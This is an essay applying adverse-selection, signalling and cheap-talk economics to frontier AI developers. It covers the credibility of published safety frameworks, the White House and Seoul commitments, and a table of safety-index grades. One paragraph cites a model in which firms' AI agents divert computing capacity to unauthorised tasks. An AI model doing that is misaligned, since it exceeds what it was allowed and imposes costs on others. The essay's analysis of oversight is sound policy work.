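# Adverse selection among AI developers during capability booms and the credibility of published safety commitments

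## Hidden safety quality and why it can drive out careful developers

Adverse selection occurs when the mix of sellers in a market, entrants to an industry or members of a scheme gets worse because the other side cannot tell good ones from bad. The idea comes from the economics of insurance and used cars, and it may also apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies differ in safety quality, which is how much real care a developer takes to prevent harm from its models. A developer is called careful here if its safety quality is high and careless if it is low. These labels simplify the model and are not judgments of real companies, which lie somewhere between the two.

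Outsiders cannot observe safety quality directly, but they can read developers' safety commitments, which are public promises about testing, safeguards, disclosure or pausing. The difference between what developers promise and how careful they are matters most in a capability boom, a period when AI capabilities, investment and expected profits all rise quickly. This is because careful and careless developers alike can get more money during a boom.

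### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account, "lemon" being American slang for a bad car. After driving a car for a while, its owner has a much better idea than any later buyer of whether it is good. Buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad, so both kinds sell at one price, which reflects the average quality. The owner of a good car cannot get what it is worth and tends to keep it, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

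In the worst case the market disappears. Akerlof imagines cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*, so no buyer will pay *p*. This is true at any price, so no cars are sold.

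*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize to Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, uses a simpler version with only two levels of quality. The same structure can be applied to AI developers with invented numbers. Buyers value a careful developer's product at 100 and a careless developer's at 60. The careful product costs 85 to supply and the careless one 50. If buyers can tell the two apart, both sell at a gain, 15 for the careful product and 10 for the careless one.

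Now suppose that buyers cannot tell them apart but know the share of developers who are careful, *q*. Competition among buyers pushes the price up to what they expect the product to be worth:

price = 100*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 + 40*q*

Careful developers cover their cost of 85 only if 40*q* is at least 25, so *q* must be at least 0.625. If 7 out of 10 developers are careful, the price is 88 and the careful ones stay. If 6 out of 10 are careful, the price is 84 and the careful ones leave.

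| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to buyers | 100 | 60 |
| Cost of supply | 85 | 50 |
| Profit per sale at a price of 88 (7 of 10 careful) | 3 | 38 |
| Profit per sale at a price of 84 (6 of 10 careful) | −1 | 34 |

Once the careful developers have gone, buyers know what remains and pay 60, so they do not overpay. The loss is the gain of 15 that each careful product would have created if it were still sold. Akerlof makes the same point about dishonest trade, whose cost includes the honest business it drives out as well as the cheated buyer's loss. Even at a price of 88, when careful developers stay in the market, a careful developer earns 3 and a careless one earns 38.

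The example ignores that AI models differ in capability and price, and that a developer with patient investors can sell below cost for years. It also assumes that developers care only about profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the same assumption in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* to analyse something like a worst case, but call it implausible because the people who run and staff these companies mostly do care about harm. The numbers above also seem best read as something like a worst case.

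### Moral hazard, signals and screening

A used car is good or bad before it reaches the market, but a developer chooses how long to test a model and how much to spend on safeguards, and can change its mind. This makes moral hazard possible, where a party takes less care because nobody observes or penalises its conduct. If one of the 7 careful developers in the market of 10 quietly cuts its care, its cost falls from 85 to 50. The price falls only from 88 to 84, because buyers notice the lower average quality but cannot tell which developer caused it. That developer's profit per sale rises from 3 to 34, while the six that are still careful now lose 1 on every sale.

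Akerlof explains in his introduction that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. Moral hazard, which changes how participants behave, and adverse selection, which changes who takes part, can therefore reinforce each other. Average safety across the AI industry could fall because of either, and only a record of individual developers over time would show which.

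In a pooling outcome, careful and careless developers send the same message, so buyers learn nothing from it and assume each developer is about as safe as the average. In a separating outcome, the two kinds act differently, so outsiders can tell them apart. Spence and Stiglitz each studied a way to move from pooling to separation.

Spence's route is signalling, in which the informed party takes a visible action to show its quality. In his model of the job market, employers cannot see which applicants are productive, but they can see education, which takes productive people less effort, money or time. Spence assumes that education teaches nothing useful. It can still work as a signal if the higher wage is not enough to make the extra schooling worthwhile for less productive applicants. In the developer example, a careless developer that passes for careful can charge 100 instead of 60, so a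 credible signal must cost it more than 40. The careful developer has a margin of only 15 to spend on the same signal. On these numbers, an action that costs both the same amount cannot separate them, even if that amount is close to zero.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this reasoning to AI companies and concludes that a stated commitment to behave ethically cannot by itself signal ethical intent. The commitment is informative only if companies that make it can be relied on to behave differently from those that do not. Even a workable signal does not guarantee that the two groups can be told apart. Spence's model has another stable outcome in which employers ignore education and pay everyone the same average wage, so nobody has a reason to acquire it.

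In screening, the uninformed party sets a test, contract or rule that leads the informed party to reveal what it knows. Michael Rothschild and Stiglitz worked this out for insurers that cannot see which customers are accident-prone. The insurer offers full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. High-risk customers choose full cover because they expect to claim, and low-risk customers accept partial cover to save on the premium. The uninsured part of the loss is just large enough to deter high-risk customers from the cheaper policy. In this model, a single policy for everybody cannot last, because a rival insurer could lure away the low-risk customers with an offer that appeals only to them. For AI developers, the screening party could be a corporate customer, an insurer or a legislature.

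### Why outsiders cannot see safety quality

Most of what makes a developer careful happens inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on developers, reports that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how companies build, evaluate and safeguard their systems. When outsiders do assess non-public information, the developer can substantially influence when they do so, what they examine and whether the results are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of researchers, adds that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, and that training costs make independent replication infeasible.

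Regulators are not much better placed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that they cannot independently find out which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. A regulator may need facts such as the computing power behind a model to show that a law covers a company, but it may have no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

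More disclosure would not fully solve the problem, because safety is hard to measure even for people who understand the technology. Askell and her co-authors compare the buyer of an AI system with someone judging aviation software, and note that the decisions of neural networks are notoriously hard to explain. Unlike Akerlof's car owner, who knows the car, a developer may be wrong about its own product and release a risky system in good faith. The developer's private knowledge is mainly about how careful it was, such as how long it tested, which warnings it acted on, and what it skipped to meet a launch date.

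Even a tenfold difference in the risk of severe failure is hard to detect from a developer's record until such a failure happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a severe failure once in a thousand years of operation and a careless one once in a hundred. A buyer who is initially 70% confident that a developer is careful should be about 70.2% confident after one year without a severe failure, and roughly 72% confident after ten.

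Askell and her co-authors object that a "wait and see" approach leaves customers and the public exposed, especially where a failure is irreversible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, contrast AI with traditional high-risk industries, whose safety practices grew out of accidents. Some possible AI harms, such as help with a biological weapon, could be too large for developers to wait and learn from them.

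A customer may never learn whether an AI model is safe, whereas the car owner in Akerlof's example learns the car's quality by driving it. A law firm could use a model happily for years without knowing whether it would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. Customers learn a system's ordinary quality much faster. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), people choose among AI systems of hidden quality and learn over repeated trials, so the experiment bears more on everyday performance than on rare disasters.

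### When the harm falls on someone else

In the market for lemons, the buyer of a bad car bears the loss. With AI, much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything, which economists call a negative externality. Ordinary products have these too, and Askell and her co-authors cite a 2018 recall of Volkswagen cars over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as the people inside. They argue that AI has more of them, and that the harm is often too diffuse to attribute to one company. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of non-consensual intimate images, where the price of the tool doesn't reflect the harm to the victim.

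Other companies can be among the victims. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of one firm's AI agents imposing costs on another firm. In Pinter's economic model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. The more they divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hits everyone becomes. Each investor allows for that loss but treats its probability as given, and so ignores their own contribution to it. The model is theoretical and has no empirical estimates, and in a two-sector version the market can even invest too little in AI. But the mechanism does not depend on anyone being deceived.

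In the running example, care adds 40 to the value of the product, and so far we have assumed that buyers receive all of it. Let *s* be the share that goes to buyers, with the rest going to outsiders as harm avoided. If buyers see quality perfectly, they pay 60 + 40*s* for the careful product, which costs 85, so its developer breaks even only if *s* is at least 0.625. If half the benefit goes to outsiders, buyers pay only 80 and the careful developer leaves the market, even though everyone knows it is careful and its product would have been worth 100 to society.

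Hidden quality and third-party harm also compound each other. With both present, the price is 60 + 40*sq*. If 7 out of 10 developers are careful, the careful ones survive only if buyers receive at least 89% of the benefit of care. This condition is hard to meet for a technology whose worst risks fall on the general public. Better information would fix the lemons problem but not the problem of third-party harm, because buyers may underpay even for safety they can see. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the AI supply chain and derives a related reason that the developer of an underlying model may underinvest in safety, which is that the companies building on the model do not fully pay the developer for the value of its safety work.

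### What developers have promised

Since 2023 governments have asked developers to state publicly how they will handle these risks. In July of that year seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They committed to carry out security testing before release, partly by independent experts; to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft; and to report publicly what each system can and cannot do (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023, archived by AGORA). Eight more companies joined in September (White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

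The next round of commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen developers from several countries, including Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu, agreed to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each of them to publish a safety framework and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

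A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It consists mainly of if-then commitments. For example, the developer commits to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and her co-authors counted twelve published frameworks and scored them against practice in other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%.

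The required response usually becomes stricter as the danger grows. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level, where it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, requires security controls and safeguards. At the "Critical" level, where a model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, OpenAI must halt further development until its safeguards meet a specified standard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that conditions for halting are common in such documents.

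Both halves of an if-then commitment depend on care that outsiders cannot see. The developer generally chooses the tests, decides how hard to look for a dangerous capability and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* finds no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Outside assessments of whether companies follow their own frameworks are also scarce, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standard external audit exists.

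## Whether a boom draws in less careful developers

The lemons example in the last section had a fixed set of ten developers, seven of them careful. A capability boom brings in new developers, and if most of them are careless, the average level of care falls and careful developers may have to leave. The simplest model of entry, however, predicts that easy money attracts careful companies.

### Who enters first

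A company deciding whether to build frontier models (the most capable of their time) can compare what it expects to win with what it must spend. It enters if

*pV* ≥ *F* + *c*

Here *p* is a company's chance of success, *V* is the prize for succeeding, *F* is the fixed cost of staff and computing power, and *c* is what the company spends on care. Suppose every company has a 10% chance of success and a fixed cost of $50 million. A careful company spends another $35 million on care and a careless one spends nothing, so, as in the earlier example, the careful company's total cost is $85 million and the careless company's is $50 million. The careless company enters once the prize reaches $500 million, while the careful one needs $850 million.

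At a prize of $600 million, only careless companies enter, so the worry about booms is partly right. But if the prize then grows to $900 million, the careless companies have already entered, and the increase changes the decision only for careful ones. The same holds with many levels of care. A company enters if its spending on care, *c*, is no more than *pV* − *F*, so a larger prize draws in companies that spend more on care than any already in the market. Similarly, in Akerlof's used-car market, a higher price brings in better cars.

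The rule gives every company the same chance of success. But extra testing could delay a careful company's launch and lower its chance, which would raise the prize it needs to enter. Crowding also raises the prize it needs. If the early careless entrants cut everyone else's chance from 10% to 5%, the careful company needs a prize of $1.7 billion, so a boom that takes the prize to $900 million would not be enough for it to enter.

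### When the result reverses

Most companies cannot pay for a frontier model themselves, so funders also decide who enters. Suppose funders normally reject nine out of ten careless applicants but only five out of ten in a boom. Five times as many careless developers would then enter, even if the pool of applicants stayed the same. This assumes that funders screened for safety before the boom. A bank has a direct reason to turn away a borrower who may not repay, but an investor in AI can profit from a careless developer if the harm falls on other people.

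The effect of cheaper technology is less obvious. In the entry rule, a lower fixed cost has the same effect as a larger prize, so it can also bring in careful companies. The result depends on the size of the prize and who gets the saving. Suppose a company can build on a model that somebody else has released, which cuts its fixed cost from $50 million to $10 million. The careless company now needs a prize of only $100 million, and the careful one needs $450 million. If the prize is $400 million, nobody would have entered before, and now only the careless company does. The gap between the two required prizes is even wider if careful companies refuse to build on a model whose training they cannot check, because they still pay the full $50 million.

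The last condition concerns companies that misjudge the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each take a step that would significantly affect the others. Even if they all want only the common good, someone will take the step too often if each acts on their own judgement, because it takes only one person who underestimates the harm.

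The more companies there are deciding whether to attempt a dangerous project, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead. Suppose a project is too dangerous to attempt, and each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 10% with one company, 65% with ten, and 77% with fourteen. Real companies read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are probably not independent and the increase would be smaller.

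The curse does not imply that later entrants worry less than earlier ones. If companies weigh profit against the harm they expect to cause, the least worried enter first, and a larger potential profit draws in companies that are more worried, as with the cost of care. But a boom also increases the number of companies that could build a dangerous system, which raises the chance that at least one badly underestimates the risk.

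An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their proposed remedy, a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. This is a fair objection to a general rule against independent action, but it is weaker for irreversible harms, because the historical record consists mostly of mistakes that people survived.

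### Four new entrants in the running example

Suppose that four companies join the original ten and only one of them is careful. The market now has 8 careful developers out of 14, and buyers, who still cannot tell them apart, pay

60 + 40 × 8/14 ≈ 82.9

Careful developers, whose cost is 85, lose about 2.1 on every sale, while careless ones earn 32.9. A small change in who enters would prevent this loss. If two of the four newcomers had been careful, the price would have been 85.7 and careful developers would have earned 0.7 per sale.

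A boom may also make buyers willing to pay more for any AI product. If they value products from careful and careless developers alike at 10 more than before, the price with 8 careful developers out of 14 is about 92.9, and the careful ones earn 7.9. Careful developers can then survive if they make up at least 37.5% of the market, down from 62.5% before. So a boom could worsen the mix of developers while hiding the effect. If demand then fell back, careful developers would be the first to lose money.

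The total risk may matter more to the public than the average level of care. At the failure rates assumed earlier (once in a thousand years for a careful developer, once in a hundred for a careless one), the original ten developers would together have a severe failure about every 27 years, and the fourteen about every 15 years. Even if all four newcomers had been careful, the interval would have shortened to about 24 years.

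### Lending booms

Economists have asked a similar question about borrowers, and the answer depends on which borrower is marginal, meaning only just willing to apply. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss studied borrowers whose projects have the same average return but different risk. Suppose a safe project always pays 130, while a risky one pays 260 half the time and otherwise nothing. If the borrower must repay 120, the safe project earns a profit of 10 and the risky one an average profit of 70, because the lender bears the loss when it fails. If the repayment rises to 131, the safe borrower drops out and the risky one stays, so cheaper credit brings safe borrowers back.

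de Meza and Webb (1987), in *Too much investment*, reach the opposite conclusion under different assumptions. In their setting, lenders' ignorance of their borrowers leads to more investment than is socially efficient, and an interest rate above the free-market level corrects it. The reasoning is easiest to see if all projects pay the same when they succeed but differ in how likely they are to succeed. Say success pays 150, failure pays nothing, and the founder could earn 10 in a job instead. If the repayment is 130, founders apply if their chance of success is at least 50%. If it falls to 110, they apply with a chance as low as 25%, so cheap credit draws in the weaker founders.

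A more general model by Keen contains both results as special cases. When companies can only borrow, too many high-risk, high-return projects get funded and too few low-risk, low-return ones do. When they can also sell shares, there is too much investment overall, under conditions Keen considers reasonable. This second case seems closer to the situation of AI start-ups, which rely heavily on selling shares. But all of these models concern whether a project makes money, and investors can do very well by funding a careless developer.

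Lenders can also have good reasons to relax their checks during a boom. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), in *Lending Booms and Lending Standards*, model banks that each have private information about different borrowers. A bank normally worries that a rival has already rejected a new applicant. Suppose a bank's applicants are ten of these rejects, all bad risks, and ten first-time borrowers, eight of them good. Only 8 of the 20 are good, so checking them is worthwhile. If a boom raises the number of first-time borrowers to forty, with the same share of good risks, 32 of the 50 applicants are good and the bank may save money by lending to everyone without checking. In the model, looser standards produce more credit and a larger total gain for banks and borrowers, but also worse loans and a greater risk of financial instability.

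*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) tested this type of theory on the American mortgage market. It used more than 50 million loan applications from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006, when subprime loans (those made to riskier borrowers) grew from 9% to 20% of new mortgages. It measured lending standards mainly by the share of applications that lenders denied, and controlled for incomes, unemployment, house prices and lasting differences between areas.

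Subprime lenders became less strict where applications grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in applications (on a logarithmic scale) reduced their denial rate by 4 percentage points, from an average of about 50%. A similar increase in the number of competing lenders reduced it by 3 points. Late payments later rose more sharply in areas where applications had grown faster. The result held when the authors used migration between cities to isolate changes in applications that lending standards were unlikely to have caused, though they still advise caution in treating it as causal.

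On average, new subprime lenders denied 47% of applications and established ones 51%, a small gap in a raw comparison. The more important change was among established lenders, which denied fewer applications where newcomers had won a larger share of the market. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues think that local lenders cut their standards to keep up with entrants that could borrow more cheaply. If AI followed this pattern, the problem would be moral hazard more than adverse selection, because entry could lower safety by changing how existing developers behave, even if the entrants were no worse.

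The boom had no such effect on prime lenders, who serve borrowers with good credit records. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues suggest that hidden information mattered less in the prime market because lenders could look up a borrower's history. On safety, AI developers resemble subprime borrowers because they have short histories and outsiders can check little about them. Denial rates were also lower where lenders resold more of their loans within a year. An investor who expects to sell a stake in an AI company before anything goes wrong may likewise have less reason to look closely.

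### Venture booms

Start-ups are a closer match to AI developers than home buyers are. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups, first funded by venture capital between 1985 and 2004, until the end of 2010. They measured market activity by counting the other start-ups first funded in the same quarter. A start-up first funded in a quarter at the 75th percentile of activity had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% at the 25th percentile.

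The successes among start-ups funded in busy periods were also bigger. Among start-ups that went public, the same move from a quiet quarter to a busy one was associated with a valuation about $54 million higher. Start-ups from busy periods also held more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors in hot markets backed riskier companies, not simply worse ones, which would have done badly on every measure.

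They then asked whether inexperienced investors caused the rise in failures. The rise was almost unchanged when they compared each investor with itself over time, so it came mainly from the same investors making different choices. The larger successes came mostly from experienced investors. To test whether money itself mattered, they looked at increases in venture funding that followed successful fundraising by buyout funds, which invest in established businesses. Pension funds and university endowments tend to allocate money to both kinds of fund together, so these increases should have little to do with how promising new technologies are at the time. The effects were larger in this test, which suggests that plentiful money changes what investors fund.

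Greater variation is good for a venture investor, since one huge success can pay for many bankruptcies. It may be bad for the public if safety varies too, because one developer's excellent safeguards do not make up for another's disaster. Bankruptcy is also a poor measure of carelessness, because a start-up can fail without hurting anyone except its investors and staff. The study therefore supports the claim that funders accept more risk in a boom, but it cannot show whether they accept more risk to outsiders.

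In *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021) review the research and find signs that investors' discipline can slip as they compete for the best deals. Founders increasingly keep control through shares with extra votes, and press accounts describe investors promising to interfere less. Cloud computing also lowered costs from 2006 onwards by letting start-ups rent computers instead of buying them, and early-stage investment grew substantially.

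But a boom does not always produce more entrants. Janeway and colleagues report that very large funding rounds for mature start-ups have become more common since 2014, while fewer start-ups have received early funding. The fall was steeper in sectors with more late-stage money. They also cite research on 46 new products, from cars to penicillin, that found a rush of entrants followed by a shakeout, a pattern that began long before the venture capital industry existed. In AI, a few companies raise enormous sums, so it could matter more which developers survive than which ones enter.

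### The entrants in frontier AI

AI developers have raised large sums. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021 and announced a $30 billion round in February 2026. xAI announced a $20 billion round in January 2026. Janeway and colleagues put venture investment in start-ups worldwide at just over $250 billion in 2019, up from less than $40 billion in 2009. The two 2026 rounds together equal about a fifth of the 2019 total. Some developers raised money before releasing a product. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, about two months after its founding and before it had released a model. Safe Superintelligence, whose founders say that building safe superintelligence is its only goal, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product.

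The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best available comparison of how careful the main developers are. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition (Summer 2026) in July. It normally publishes two editions a year, so the next would be due around December.

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance, and information sharing. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against absolute standards. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged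 the six areas to get an overall score out of 4.3.

The table lists the companies by founding date. What counts as a first major language model is partly a matter of judgement.

| Developer | Founding date | First major language model | First safety framework | Summer 2026 grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | Qwen (2023) | None | D− (0.87) |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Gopher (2021) | May 2024 | C (2.01) |
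| Meta | 2013 (AI laboratory) | Llama (2023) | February 2025 | D+ (1.32) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | GPT-3 (2020) | December 2023 | C (2.28) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | GLM-130B (2022) | None | D− (0.88) |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude (2023) | September 2023 | C+ (2.66) |
| Mistral | 2023 | Mistral 7B (2023) | None in full | F (0.33) |
| xAI | 2023 | Grok-1 (2023) | February 2025 (draft) | F (0.65) |
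| DeepSeek | 2023 | DeepSeek LLM (2023) | None | F (0.47) |

At first sight, the grades fit the worry that booms draw in less careful developers. The three companies founded in 2023, just after ChatGPT set off the current rush, are the only three with an F. They average 0.48, compared with 1.67 for the other six. If grades were unrelated to founding dates, the three newest companies would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the bottom three places. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was already visible in the grades before it was tested.

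Anthropic is the clearest counterexample. Former OpenAI employees who were concerned about safety founded it in 2021, later than five of the other companies in the table. It has the highest grade, a C+, though that is modest on an absolute scale. Its first Claude model came out in 2023, the same year as the first models from Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. The entry rule allows for this because a growing prize can bring in a company that plans to spend heavily on care. However, Anthropic's founders arguably committed themselves before the boom really took off, so the company may be weak evidence about who enters at the height of one.

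Neither age nor size seems to explain much of the difference in grades. The newest companies may have scored low because building a safety team and writing policies take time, but Anthropic published its framework when it was less than three years old, and Mistral and DeepSeek are now both more than three. Alibaba and Meta are huge and scored poorly, while Google is far larger than Anthropic and scored lower.

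Scores are harder to compare across countries. All three Chinese companies scored below 1, and none has published a safety framework. But Chinese companies work under binding national rules, while Western ones have relied more on voluntary policies and public documents. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a description of the Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, but a grading system that rewards published policies may still favour the Western approach. The three Fs went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

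Companies' grades also correlate closely with how they release their models. The top three keep the weights of their strongest models private, while the other six have all published the weights of major models. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it, and the developer can neither monitor how people use it nor withdraw it. One indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. Some people would call open release careless, while others value it because outsiders can inspect the model, and this disagreement can't be resolved from the grades.

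The most serious problem is that the grades partly reflect willingness to disclose. Each of the five companies that answered the survey scored higher than all four that did not. xAI had answered for every previous edition but did not this time, and its grade fell from D to F. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety, and that it cannot check what companies claim. A careful but secretive company would therefore get a bad grade, and a careless company with good documents could get a better grade than it deserves.

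Changes in the average grade need similar caution. The nine companies average 1.27, but without Mistral, which had no grade in the previous edition, the average is 1.39. Adding Mistral lowered the average without any company becoming less careful. The index also leaves out most entrants, because it concentrates on companies that have reached the frontier. Safe Superintelligence has no grade, and neither do the many start-ups that tried to reach the frontier and failed. The nine graded companies are survivors, and there are too few of them to show what kind of company a boom attracts.

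A fairer test would compare companies at the same stage of development. A rough way to do this is to count the time from a company's first major model to its first safety framework. Anthropic took about six months, xAI took about fifteen months to publish a draft, and OpenAI took more than three years. OpenAI had no example to follow until Anthropic published its framework, three months before OpenAI's own, whereas xAI published its draft after governments had asked for such documents at the Seoul summit. xAI looks more careful than OpenAI on this measure, but the experts gave xAI an F and noted that its procedures don't connect a breached threshold to a decision about release.

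## Why careful and careless developers publish similar commitments

The date of a company's first safety framework is a poor guide to how careful the company is, partly because a framework costs little to publish. In the running example, careful products cost 85 and sell for 100 if buyers recognise them, while careless ones cost 50 and sell for 60. Suppose a framework costs either kind of developer 1 per sale, and buyers assume that anyone who publishes one is careful. A careless developer then earns 100 − 50 − 1 = 49 per sale if it publishes and 10 if it doesn't, so it publishes too.

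Buyers would soon learn that every developer publishes commitments and go back to paying for average quality, which is 88 if 7 out of 10 developers are careful. But each developer would keep publishing, because if it stopped, buyers would assume it was careless and offer only 60.

| Profit per sale | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes, and buyers believe it | 14 | 49 |
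| Publishes, and buyers know that everyone does | 2 | 37 |
| Stays silent while the others publish | −25 | 10 |

So all ten developers publish and buyers learn nothing. The careful ones are slightly worse off than if frameworks had never existed, because they earn 2 per sale instead of 3. They need to make up 65% of the market to break even, up from 62.5%.

As in Spence's job market, there is another stable outcome, in which buyers ignore frameworks and no company publishes one. A government that asks every company for a framework can push the industry out of this outcome, because failing to publish one then looks suspicious.

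### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic model in 1982. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises the model as showing that messages become less informative as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until they carry no information.

Careful and careless developers both want buyers to think they are careful, so buyers cannot tell them apart by a claim of care alone. Claims that are neither binding nor verifiable can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, a developer has good reason to be honest about which of its models is better at translation, because a customer who buys the wrong one will complain.

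Later models add a cost of lying or a reputation that the sender can lose. Suppose outsiders catch one broken promise in ten, and getting caught costs a developer the equivalent of 100 per sale. A false promise then costs a careless developer 10 on average, well below the 27 it gains by publishing along with everyone else. This deterrent disappears if the developer promises only what it "may" do, because it cannot break such a promise.

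### Discretionary wording

Safety frameworks contain a lot of discretionary language. In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". Under the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary". G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to seeking outside advice on its tests and safeguards "as deemed appropriate".

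In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) ranks commitments by how firm they are, from "must" down to "may". A plain present-tense statement such as "we test every model" counts as firm, because in a policy document it describes a standing practice. About three quarters of the changes Zhu traced between versions of frameworks weakened or removed a commitment.

The conditions that trigger a commitment can be just as loose. Many frameworks require more safeguards if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without defining "meaningful". xAI's framework, by contrast, defines an intolerable misuse as one that causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up its own development is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no framework sets a measurable standard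 for the safeguards themselves, such as a limit on how often users can trick a model into giving dangerous answers.

Companies define their safety thresholds differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AI Safety Levels at Anthropic, Critical Capability Thresholds at Amazon and four risk levels at Microsoft. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that such thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit. A company can therefore justify how fast it releases models while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'.

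Even when a threshold is precise, the company itself makes the final decisions. OpenAI's leadership makes all of them, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the final decisions.

A vague commitment does not show that a developer is careless. Nobody knows which safeguards will work on models that do not exist yet, so a rigid promise could commit a company to the wrong ones. Detailed promises may also expose it to lawsuits. A careful developer might write that it "may" use a safeguard so that it can switch to a better one later. A careless developer might use the same word to avoid adopting any safeguard, and readers cannot tell from the wording which reason applies.

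### Summit deadlines

Governments have also encouraged companies to publish at the same time. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 gave companies until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes the rush that followed, in which Google DeepMind updated its framework and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 published new ones.

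Before governments asked for frameworks, publishing one at least showed some initiative. Once governments set a deadline, publishing one may show only that a company wants to stay on good terms with them. A company can also meet the deadline with a framework of any quality.

But a deadline does show which companies miss it. Soon after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online collection of these documents, listed seven signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia has since published a framework. Not counting IBM and Samsung, twelve of the 20 companies that eventually signed now have one, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026.

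### Sixteen companies and one set of promises

Sixteen companies signed essentially the same White House commitments, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in July 2024, so the commitments offer a way to see how much signing reveals about a company. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises.

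The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the text. They used only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, so a practice it kept private scored zero.

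The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Companies that had made the same promises differed widely in how much evidence they could or would give of keeping them.

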